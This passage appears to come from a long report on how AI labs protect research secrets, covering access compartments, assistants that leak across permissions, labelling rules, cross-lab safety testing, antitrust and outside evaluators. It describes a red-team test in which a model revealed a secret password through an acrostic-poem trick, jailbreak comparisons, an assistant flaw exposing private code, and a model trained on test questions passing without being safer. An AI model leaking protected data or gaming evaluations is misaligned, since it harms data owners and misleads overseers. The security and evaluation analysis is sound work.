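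OpenAI went further when it released three more discoveries on 26 October. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as a kind of raw research data. The company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand the results and advise on how to release them. This answers one of Buckmaster's complaints, that the rush to publish had left mathematicians with barely readable proofs and little time to discuss them. Shepherds who know a field may also recognise whose ideas a proof builds on and make sure those people get credit.

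But shepherds begin work only once a proof exists, which is too late to stop a project that began with a rumour. They also can't tell whether a customer's draft was in the training data. Asking outside experts about a problem before starting on it might sometimes prevent a race, if one of them knew that a colleague was close to finishing. But it would also tell the experts what OpenAI was planning, and could start a new rumour.

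OpenAI is also offering 100,000 researchers at selected academic institutions free use of its leading models (*Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*). Every researcher who uses them to work on unpublished ideas adds to what OpenAI holds. For these researchers, the most valuable term may be a written promise that their work won't enter training data, even in de-identified form.

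Anthropic's known follow-up was a preprint, posted on 11 October, that describes a survey of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins, according to Recul. Biologists can use it to judge the finding and, if the Copenhagen team publishes, to compare the two papers, but it doesn't let them check the statements about transcripts.

Mestre decided not to wait for such a check and said he would stop using Claude (*Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article). That protects his future work but leaves him without a useful tool. A scientist could instead run a model with openly available weights on a university's own computers. This would keep drafts away from the company's employees, agents and training data, but the model would be weaker.

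Scientists can also protect their claim to have been first by publishing a hash of their work instead of the work itself. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice nobody can produce a different file with the same code. If Buckmaster and Alpöge had published the hash of their Lean proof on 22 August, they could later have proved that they had it by that date, without revealing anything about the mathematics. But if two well-known mathematicians post an unexplained hash, people will guess that they have solved something, and in September a guess like that was enough to set OpenAI's agents to work.

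## AI assistants that can read across projects

In RAND's example of the training recipe, Dr. Chen gets only a summary because the head of another team decides what to send her. Suppose her company then gives all staff a coding assistant that can search all the company's code. Chen asks how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data, and the answer includes the recipe's settings. The assistant has wider permissions than Chen and read a file she isn't allowed to open, so she got the settings without opening the file herself or asking anyone to break a rule.

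Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include this leak among their 44 ways of stealing an insight. It can happen by accident, or an intruder using an ordinary employee's account can ask the assistant for material that the account can't open. Security staff at leading AI companies told them that this kind of leak was a growing concern. In 2025 researchers showed that a flaw in GitHub's Copilot chat assistant could expose source code and login keys from private repositories.

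An assistant can also reveal a secret without searching for it. It may have saved notes from a conversation with someone on the project, or the company may have trained it on the project's files. The company can delete the notes and restrict searches, but it can't easily remove what a model has learned. This problem came up in a 2026 debate about American military secrets.

### Training on classified data

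In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Models already answered questions about classified documents but were not trained on them. Training would embed surveillance reports and battlefield assessments in the models, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*.

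A defence official said training would take place in data centres approved for secret work, using a copy of the company's model. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and the company's employees would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The Pentagon would first test how well the models performed with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

According to *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), the report drew immediate criticism, and compartments may be one reason. Intelligence agencies depend on compartments because a leak may get people killed. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, gave the example of an analyst who works on Iraq and should not read reports from secret sources on Chinese military technology. If a model had been trained on both sets of files, the analyst could ask it for the real names of American sources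 in Asia. "Compartmentalization goes out the window," Raymond said. He now runs Unstructured, a company that prepares files for systems that look documents up instead of training on them, so he would profit if agencies took his advice.

Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, saw a dilemma: "Feed it enough, it knows too much." An assistant that gets too little can't do its job. Training a model further has practical advantages over having it look documents up. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, a Microsoft paper by Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), cites evidence that training gives the model a better grasp of a specialist field. It also makes each question cheaper to answer, because the user has to supply less background.

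The official and Raymond were concerned with different leaks. Approved data centres and cleared engineers keep secrets from outsiders, including most of the AI company's staff, but they don't determine which of the government's own people may query the finished model. If the Pentagon trained a model only on satellite images, and gave it only to analysts who could already see all of those images, Raymond's objection would mostly not apply. It would apply fully to a model trained on many compartments and offered to everyone with a clearance.

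In a notice of 30 March, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026) told agencies that the existing rules on access to classified information also apply to AI systems. It banned staff from entering classified information into systems that are connected to the internet or not approved for it. It also distinguished between systems that may change in response to what users type and those that stay fixed. But it did not say who may use a model that has learned from several compartments.

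*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon was using commercial models from several companies in its classified systems. Officials were also trying "military-tuned" models on GenAI.mil, but that platform is for unclassified work, so the tuning doesn't show that anyone had trained a model on secrets. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, where staff couldn't build agents or connect the AI to their email. This is one person's impression, but a difference that large would pressure any agency to loosen its rules.

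### Labels that follow an answer

Agencies and companies can keep an assistant's answers inside compartments by labelling them. An answer gets the labels of everything that went into it, and a reader needs clearance for all of them. Let *L(d)* be the set of compartments named on document *d*, and *C(r)* the set that reader *r* may enter. If the assistant builds an answer from documents *d₁* to *dₙ*, then

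L(answer) = L(d₁) ∪ L(d₂) ∪ … ∪ L(dₙ)

and *r* may read the answer only if *L(answer)* ⊆ *C(r)*.

Suppose a lab has two secret projects. Heron is a new way to train reasoning models, and Otter is a cheaper way to run them. Priya works on Heron, and Lena, who plans the lab's computing budget, is cleared for both.

| Request | What the assistant uses | Labels on the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
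| Priya asks why Heron's last test failed | Two Heron reports | Heron | She may read it |
| Lena asks which projects need more chips | Heron's plan and Otter's plan | Heron, Otter | She may read it |
| Lena asks the assistant to email that answer to Priya | The previous answer | Heron, Otter | Refused, because Priya isn't cleared for Otter |
| Priya asks which projects need more chips | Heron's plan only | Heron | She may read it, but it is incomplete |
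| Lena, still in her first conversation, asks for the office holidays | The public calendar and the conversation so far | Heron, Otter | She may read it but can't forward it to Priya |

The last result occurs even though the holidays aren't secret, because the assistant's input included both projects' plans when it wrote the answer. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input affected which words, so the software has to treat all of it as having affected the answer. Lena can avoid the problem by starting a new conversation, provided the assistant doesn't carry over notes from the old one. Any notes it keeps also need labels.

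Labels accumulate under this rule. If Lena's answer goes into a budget memo, and the memo goes into next year's plan, almost nobody who has to carry out the plan can read it. RAND's file tracking at ISL4 would have the same effect. The lab therefore needs people who can approve a version without the secrets and remove its labels, much as an ALPINE researcher writes a summary for Dr. Chen. If approval is slow, staff will be tempted to retype the useful parts into an unlabelled file.

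### One secret document in the weights

The rule is workable for retrieved documents because the software can track which ones it opened for each question. It is much harder to apply to a model trained on the documents. Bhatt and colleagues apply it to fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller collection of documents. They start with a model trained only on public data and let a person use the fine-tuned version only if she is authorised to open every document in the collection.

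If the lab fine-tunes a model on 10,000 Heron documents and one Otter report, Priya can't use it, even to fix the spelling in an email. In the earlier example company, which had ten compartments of 50 people each and nobody in more than one, nobody would be authorised to use a model trained on just two compartments.

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model's knowledge as entangled and spread across the whole network, so the Otter report has no separate set of weights to label and restrict, though that would be more convenient.

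Bhatt and colleagues defend the rule against the objection that it is too strict. They argue that no one can guarantee a model will retain almost nothing from one report among 10,000, although it may, and that larger models tend to memorise more. A model can also reveal a policy or plan by paraphrasing it, which a filter for copied text would miss. Differential privacy is another option. It mathematically limits how much any single document can affect the model during training. However, a secret project usually fills many related documents, and hiding their combined effect would make the model much less useful.

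I expect a company to accept a small risk of leakage for most office files. An AI lab has more reason to be strict about its research, because some of its most valuable insights can be stated in one sentence.

A company that follows the rule has to choose between training a model on more documents and letting more people use it. Suppose it has 1,000 employees, 9,000 documents open to all of them, and 1,000 Heron documents open to only 50 employees. It can train a model on the 9,000 open documents for everyone, or on all 10,000 for the Heron team. When an administrator has no preference, Bhatt and colleagues look for the option that covers the most pairs of a person and a document. The first model covers nine million pairs and the second covers 500,000, so they would choose the first.

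Finding the best combination of people and documents is very slow when the access lists are complicated, so the software uses a shortcut. For each access list in the company, it collects every document that everyone on the list may open, then adds anyone else who may open all of those documents. It keeps the combination with the most person-document pairs. Microsoft offers a version of this in Copilot Tuning, which lets companies train models on their own files. But counting pairs gives a cafeteria menu the same weight as a training recipe, so the method will tend to leave out the documents that a secret project most needs. A lab would do better to name the team first and then collect the documents that everyone on it may read.

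### Keeping an assistant inside a compartment

Companies have four main remedies, which differ in how easily they can correct a mistake or adjust to a change in staff.

| Remedy | When someone leaves the project | When someone has wrongly marked a secret document as open |
|---|---|---|
| Check permissions at retrieval | Remove her from the access list; her next search leaves out the project's files | Correct the label; people may already have seen the document |
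| Train a separate model or add-on for each compartment | Cut off her access to that model | Withdraw any model that learned from it, and retrain |
| Keep secrets out of training | No model to cut off | Withdraw the shared model, and retrain |
| Run the assistant only on local machines | Close her account | No protection against other employees |

Raymond's company and others serving the US government favour **checking permissions at retrieval**. The secret files stay in separate libraries. When the Iraq analyst asks how many warships are in the Persian Gulf, the software searches only the library she may use and sends the passages it finds to a commercial model on a secure server. The model uses them to write its answer but is not trained on them. Many of these systems delete the question and answer when the session ends.

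The software has to check more than the analyst's clearance. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposed design for controlling AI in companies, also checks the purpose of a request and whether the permission has expired. It requires a record of who or what made the search, which document versions the software used, and why it allowed or refused each document. A company could then investigate a leak without relying on the assistant's own account of what it read. If the assistant is drafting an email, Bhatt and colleagues propose also checking the recipient's permissions before the search, so that the assistant uses only documents that both people may open.

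An AI agent that works on its own needs the same limits. A lab might give a research agent one account with broad access so that it doesn't stop every few minutes to ask for permission, but anyone who can give the agent instructions could then reach everything that account can open. It is safer to run each job with the permissions of the person who started it, minus any the job doesn't need.

Some companies might prefer to tell the model the access rules and trust it to refuse requests that break them. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tests how well models follow rules based on a user's role, and compares several methods, including extra training and a separate permission check before the model answers. It cites an earlier test, OrgAccess, in which GPT-4.1, a strong model at the time, struggled when several rules applied at once. Today's models are much more capable, but a company has little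 reason to rely on a model's judgement when ordinary software can keep confidential documents out of its reach.

All of this depends on accurate labels. OrangeSlices AI's *Before You Can Ask the Question, You Have to Own the Data* says classified archives contain decades of files that people have labelled inconsistently, by outdated standards or not at all. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that the Pentagon announced a pilot programme in October 2026 that will use AI to manage classification. That could clear a backlog that people never would. But an AI system would have to read every file to label them all, and compartments are supposed to rule out an assistant with that much access. An agency would have to keep ordinary users from using it.

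**Separate models and add-on weights.** A lab can train one model for Heron and another for Otter, but storing and updating many complete models is expensive. It is cheaper to keep one shared model and train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each group. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) tests a related system, LOCKET. Each adapter applies a different policy, such as revealing private details in full or masking them, and users need a digital token to unlock each adapter.

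The LOCKET tests used three collections of text (emails from the energy company Enron, cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and Yelp reviews) and five models with between one and eight billion weights. When the token was missing or invalid, the models leaked substantially less personal information and stayed about as useful as models with other strong defences. This is encouraging for protecting names and addresses, but a training technique has no standard form that a system can learn to mask. The largest model tested was also 125 times smaller than one with a trillion weights. Reducing leaks protects a secret less well than locking the file, since one leaked sentence may be enough to reveal it.

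If each adapter learns from only one compartment, Priya's assistant can't reveal Otter's secrets, as long as the shared model has never learned them. Lena is harder to serve because the lab would have to train a third adapter on both projects, or combine two that it trained separately and check that they still work. Ten compartments have 1,023 possible combinations (2¹⁰ − 1), although a lab needs adapters only for the combinations its staff hold.

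Researchers are also trying to restrict a single model while it runs. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control* steers the model's internal signals towards what the user is allowed to know, without retraining it. *No More, No Less* would limit which of the model's internal computations a request can use. Either method could save the cost of separate models, but any confidential information the model learned would still be in its weights, so the lab would depend on the restriction never failing.

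**Keeping secrets out of training.** At ISL2, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that staff review any use of highly sensitive insights as training data and keep the resulting model inside the same security boundary as the insights. This is a sacrifice for an AI lab, because its own code and failed experiments would be excellent material for teaching a model to do AI research. The lab also has to exclude employees' conversations with the assistant from training. Otherwise, if Priya pasted in a Heron result, the next version of the shared model could learn from it.

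RAND's ban on outside coding assistants at ISL4 stops another company from receiving a lab's secrets. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) argues for running AI systems on isolated networks, citing Samsung source code that leaked through ChatGPT. A lab that already runs its own models can do this more easily than most companies. But a local assistant with access to every repository would still give Dr. Chen the recipe. ISL4 would prevent this only because it also gives each compartment its own encryption keys.

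A lab could sensibly combine these remedies by keeping secrets out of its shared model, running that model on its own machines, checking permissions on every search, and training separate models for the few projects large and stable enough to justify them. Priya's assistant still couldn't warn her that the Otter team had tried her idea last month and wasted $2 million on it. Because Lena's assistant has access to that information, her account would be the most valuable one to steal.

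## What rival labs show each other: joint tests and the cryptography findings

Competing labs repeat one another's failures because nobody is allowed to warn them. Microsoft has contractual rights to some of OpenAI's methods, but Anthropic and Google learn only what OpenAI chooses to show them. OpenAI and Anthropic have relaxed this secrecy slightly on two occasions. In 2025 they tested each other's models, and in December 2026 they jointly announced that both had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet.

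### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested the models then behind ChatGPT, including o3, a successor to o1. OpenAI (2025) published its results on 27 August, and Anthropic published a separate report.

OpenAI's testers reached Claude through its public API, the connection that customers' software uses to send questions and receive answers. They didn't get the weights, the training methods or any unreleased model. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside their models, which typically include filters that block dangerous questions, because these would have interfered with the tests. The models kept whatever caution they had learned in training, which the testers wanted to measure.

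In one test, OpenAI gave models a password, told them to keep it secret, and then tried to trick them into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 got perfect scores on the main version. When a tester asked Opus 4 for a poem whose first letters spelled the password, adding that the password was not "mushroom", the model offered a poem about mushrooms. In a related example, Opus 4 recognised the trick and explained that it would give an empty reply, but quoted the password in the explanation.

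Claude did worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its safety rules. On factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while the two OpenAI models answered more often but also gave more made-up answers. VentureBeat reported that both companies found general chat models such as GPT-4.1 easier to misuse than reasoning models.

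OpenAI warned against exact comparisons because it had developed some of the trick conversations by attacking its own models and then replayed them to Claude. Claude scored well on those, perhaps partly because nobody had yet looked for the tricks that work best on it.

The exercise gave away few secrets, since any customer could already put questions to these models. The tests were probably more sensitive. A company that sends its test questions to a rival's servers has to trust the rival not to train on them, because a model trained on the questions may pass without being any safer. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 by the time it published the results, so readers learned about the weaknesses of models it was already replacing.

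Soon after the tests, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had used Claude data for competitive purposes. The dispute shows how hard it is to limit API access to safety work, since testers and competitors send the same kind of traffic.

### A second agreement falls through

The two companies later tried to agree on legal terms for cross-testing, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* (September 2026). 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary, gives the proposed terms. Each company would have had API access only to the other's released models, and both would have promised not to keep the other's data.

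OpenAI and Anthropic did not complete a deal to test each other's AI. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relays a podcast's account that the companies had reached the contract stage and that "at some point the deal was abandoned for unknown reasons".

Ehsan suggests several possible reasons for dropping the deal. One is that a tester learns where a rival's model fails and can train its own model on the answers. This seems a weak reason, because the deal covered only released models and a competitor can buy the same answers through an ordinary account, though training on them would usually break the terms of service.

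Liability is a more convincing reason. If a rival warns a lab in writing that its model is dangerous, and the model then hurts someone, the victim's lawyers will ask why the lab kept selling it. Elon Musk, who had suggested a similar cross-testing plan, said that a lab's liability for releasing a model after such a warning "would be enormous". This liability makes warnings useful to the public, but also gives a company's lawyers a reason to avoid receiving them. Ehsan concludes that cross-testing will probably not last unless the law requires it of everyone.

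Neither arrangement covered unreleased models, which worry the labs' employees most. A rival that tested one could find a danger before customers did, but it would also learn what its competitor planned to release and how good it was.

### Two discoveries and one statement

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published nearly identical copies of a joint statement, each with its own name first. Researchers at the two companies had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models in the preceding months. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so correcting a line of code can't fix them.

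The companies said the flaws were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods that the US standards agency NIST has approved to withstand quantum computers. Both companies will move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

The labs had told the US government first, and it made the news public three days before they did. On 2 December three federal bodies announced that "American SI [super intelligence] companies have disclosed discoveries" affecting cryptography in use, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but one of them, the National Security Agency, issued its own notice that day describing "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive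 information". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the government and the labs coordinated their statements to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings.

OpenAI and Anthropic therefore agreed on a text, a publication date and a deadline for changing their own systems. They also consulted officials closely "on what to disclose and when". This required more coordination than the 2025 tests did, and it came less than three months after the two companies quarrelled over the Navier–Stokes equations.

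The two companies did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or give exact dates for the discoveries. They also didn't say whether they had found the same weakness or whether either had seen the other's work. Both signed a statement that the weaknesses don't affect the new standards, so each must have learned something about the other's finding or relied on someone who had, possibly in the government.

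"Separately" could also mean several things. OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes project after hearing a rumour about Anthropic's models, and would presumably say it found its proof separately. If one lab had heard the other had broken a cipher, it might have set its own agents to work on ciphers without seeing the other's mathematics. The dates would help outsiders judge this, but attackers might also learn from them how quickly a model can find such a flaw.

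The secrecy is reasonable while people still depend on the affected systems. By contrast, Anthropic openly described two attacks in July 2026, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. One weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody's data at risk.

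The December statement still gives attackers some help, because they now know that flaws exist, that AI models can find them, and that they don't need to search the new standards. The companies could hardly have avoided this, because they had to give everyone else a reason to switch. They also argued that other labs, including foreign ones, could make the same discoveries. But owners of affected systems can't tell which to replace first. The Rupture Brief notes, for example, that the companies did not say whether the flaws affect the elliptic-curve mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures.

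### How a clean team works

Companies that plan to merge also need to show each other secrets while they are still competitors, so that each can judge what the other is worth. But the deal may collapse. If their sales managers had swapped price lists by then, each company would know how to undercut the other, or the two might find it easier to keep prices high. Competition law can treat the exchange itself as illegal. To avoid these problems, the companies can use a clean team.

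Lawyers for the two companies first write an agreement that names the team's members and the questions they will answer. Most members are outside lawyers, accountants and consultants. Some teams also include retired employees or current ones with no say over prices, sales or plans for competing products.

Each company then puts its sensitive files, such as customer contracts, costs and launch plans, in a data room that only the team can open. The team does its analysis there and writes a report. Before executives read it, a competition lawyer removes anything that would let them work out the other company's figures. The executives might learn that a merger would save $40–60 million a year on parts, but not what the other company pays for any part.

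If the merger goes through, the companies are no longer competitors and the restrictions can end. If it fails, the members return or destroy the files, and any employees among them stay off competing work for a period set in the agreement, commonly six months to a year and sometimes longer.

No leading AI lab is publicly known to use a clean team to share secrets with a rival. The non-profit METR has evaluators inside both OpenAI and Anthropic and sees secrets from both, but its job is to assess risks. A clean team might have suited the cryptography findings. Suppose Alder and Birch, the two imaginary labs from the data-supplier example, have each broken a cipher. They hire two university cryptographers and a competition lawyer, and only these three people may read both labs' results.

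| Question from Alder's managers | What the team may tell them | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did Birch find the same flaw as we did? | Yes or no | Both labs need this to warn the government accurately |
| Which kinds of system should people replace first? | A joint list | It helps defenders and gives neither lab an advantage |
| How did Birch get its model to find the flaw? | Nothing | The method is an algorithmic insight |
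| When will Birch release that model? | Nothing | Alder could use the date to plan its own launch |

Alder learns something even from the first answer, because a yes means that Birch's unreleased model is at least good enough to find that flaw.

This arrangement works for ciphers because universities employ people who understand them. Few outsiders know the newest training methods, so a team comparing them would probably need the labs' own researchers. If six researchers spent a month on the team and then a year away from competing projects, the labs would lose six researcher-years of their best people's usual work in exchange for half a researcher-year of analysis. A member could also resign and join a rival, since non-compete agreements are generally void in California.

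### What competition law allows

American law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts always treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal, and judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. If Anthropic warns OpenAI about a flaw in a cipher, both can compete as hard as before. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the FTC said that competition law should not be an obstacle to properly sharing information about cyber threats. A joint promise to release models more slowly is much riskier, because it limits what customers can buy.

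On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged promise of this kind (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Six days earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and leaders of the other three companies publicly backed it the same day. The subscribers say this amounted to an agreement that made their subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent other paying customers across the country.

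The public replies alone look like thin evidence, because praising an essay doesn't commit a company to doing what it recommends. The plaintiffs may find the companies' private discussions more useful. IT之家's *OpenAI、Anthropic、谷歌Deepmind展开合作，共同研究AI安全措施* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg story, reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said on 15 September that the company had been in contact with Anthropic and Google about safety for several weeks. Those contacts began before the essay appeared.

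Even a doubtful suit can worry a company, because successful plaintiffs in such cases normally receive three times their losses. Suppose ten million subscribers each pay $240 a year, and a court finds that a slowdown made the service 5% less valuable. The subscribers would lose $120 million a year, and the companies would owe $360 million for each year.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and, in the essay, asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", though he did not think officials had to take part in them. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start work. Lehane agreed and compared the talks to safety cooperation in aviation. The two companies may disagree less than this suggests, because swapping test results probably needs no waiver, while agreeing on a pace of development might.

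The Department of Justice can promise not to bring an antitrust case against AI companies, but it can't stop private customers from suing. Congress can change the law for everyone, and some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

The government has been unsympathetic. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both stricter regulation and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the request as a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which is much broader than Amodei's "narrow waiver". Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a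 ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of competition-law specialists whether the law should give special protection to AI companies that coordinate for safety. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted clearer guidance from regulators. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by the lawyer Evan Miller, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

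Companies can already ask the Department of Justice to review a plan and say whether the department would sue. They can also register a joint research project, which generally limits damages to the actual loss. In the subscription example, registration would cut damages from $360 million to $120 million, but only if the court accepted that the slowdown was part of the registered research.

The specialists still don't have the guidance they want. The Department of Justice and the FTC last issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in 2024. They were working on new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

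Even so, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body without government oversight by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body would face less legal risk by publishing tests that each company could adopt or ignore than by telling all three when to release their models.

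## Who checks the walls: outside assessors, audits and whistleblowers

A company can't let the public inspect a secret project, so it must either check the project's walls itself or let in a few outsiders it trusts to do so. The most direct check is an audit, which compares the people who should have access to a compartment with those who can get in. RAND's fourth level includes an independent test of each compartment.

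### Auditing one compartment

An auditor needs the access list, the permissions set in the software, the logs of transfers and refused requests, and personnel records of who works where. She can do most of the job without reading any secrets. Suppose she reviews three months of records at the imaginary lab where Priya works on Heron, the new way to train reasoning models. Heron's access list has 50 names.

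| What the auditor checks | What she finds | What the lab should do |
|---|---|---|
| The list against actual need | Seven people have moved to other projects, and two of them still read Heron's files | Remove all seven, and ask the two why |
| Dormant accounts | Three more people are on long leave, and four senior managers have never opened a file | Suspend the three and remove the managers |
| Software permissions against the list | Two engineers who aren't on the list can get in through a group that maintains the servers | Take Heron out of that group's permissions |
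| Transfers out of the compartment | 37 of 40 had two approvals; for the other three, the same person asked and approved | Review the three, and make the software refuse self-approval |
| Attempts to cross the boundary | Of 212 refused requests, 190 came from a faulty search program, 15 were scattered mistakes, and seven came from one account that tried a different folder each night | Repair the program and investigate the account |
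| Leavers' access | Five of six leavers lost access the same day; the sixth's account still works after 23 days, and so does an AI agent she set up | Close both, and check what they opened |

Before the review, 53 people could open Heron's files: the 50 on the list, the two engineers and the woman who had left. If the lab makes all the changes, that number will fall to 36.

The log shows who approved each transfer, but not whether the summary gave away too much, so someone cleared for Heron has to read the summaries. If four of the 40 revealed the method, a random sample of ten has a 70% chance of including at least one. The auditor should also ask an uncleared volunteer to try to open Heron's folder and to question the lab's AI assistant about it. If those attempts don't appear in the log, she can't trust it for the rest of the quarter either.

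A quarterly review that covered transfers to personal accounts might have caught Linwei Ding at Google in the summer of 2022. But this kind of review can't detect what Heron's staff say at lunch. The auditor can interview them, but anyone who has broken the rule has a reason to lie.

### What a certificate covers

Business customers more often ask to see a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the company can add any of confidentiality, privacy, availability and the accuracy of its processing. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months to a year. The report given to the customer sets out the scope, the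 period, the tests and any exceptions, according to The State of AI, an online publication. Other accountants review the accounting firm's own work.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for how a company manages information security. The company assesses its risks, chooses controls and explains its choices. A certification body accredited by a national authority then checks that the company has done this and follows its own procedures.

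Both overlap with the Heron audit. The examiner usually checks whether a few people who left the company lost their access on time, and asks whether managers review permissions. But the company proposes the scope, which may cover the product that customers buy and leave out the research systems behind it. Neither scheme requires a company to keep one project's secrets from another project's staff. A lab where all 1,000 employees can read every training recipe could probably pass if it had chosen that policy deliberately and kept outsiders out.

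### Six evaluators at Anthropic

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a team from METR this kind of access. The company said it wanted to answer publicly for its decisions but couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of that information was commercially sensitive or would help malicious people.

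The team has six members, according to a Ukrainian account of the announcement, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment, the problem of getting models to pursue the aims their developers intend. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data, legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

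METR's access is tied to that of the risk-assessment teams, so if Anthropic kept a project from those teams, METR would probably not see it either.

On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the study, a much wider right than the October terms describe. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers. METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

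A committee of British MPs then asked about the redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the full report or the missing information, and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). White also summarised METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025, with AI probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Six more people have now seen the evidence, but Parliament still has to rely on their account of what it shows.

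How far that word can be trusted depends on METR's independence. A month before Anthropic announced its terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not one. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab employees. Gyges also thought METR had too few people, and pointed out that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR.

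The point about revocation is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but a bank can't revoke its examiners' access. The friendships matter less if METR keeps reporting what Anthropic withheld, because readers can judge how well the evidence supports the conclusions.

Anthropic also works with other evaluators, including the consultancy Accenture. In its September announcement of that partnership, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Another evaluator, SecureBio, has its own rule that AI developers may not redact its results to hide unfavourable findings.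 In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, warned against relying on access alone, saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

Assessors are also another target for thieves seeking secrets. In August METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that year. In March attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May others probed its public systems and tried to get internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither group accessed anything sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

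### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would give embedded evaluators employee-level access, but the agreements it announced on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are narrower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's commitment. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than what Altman had promised.

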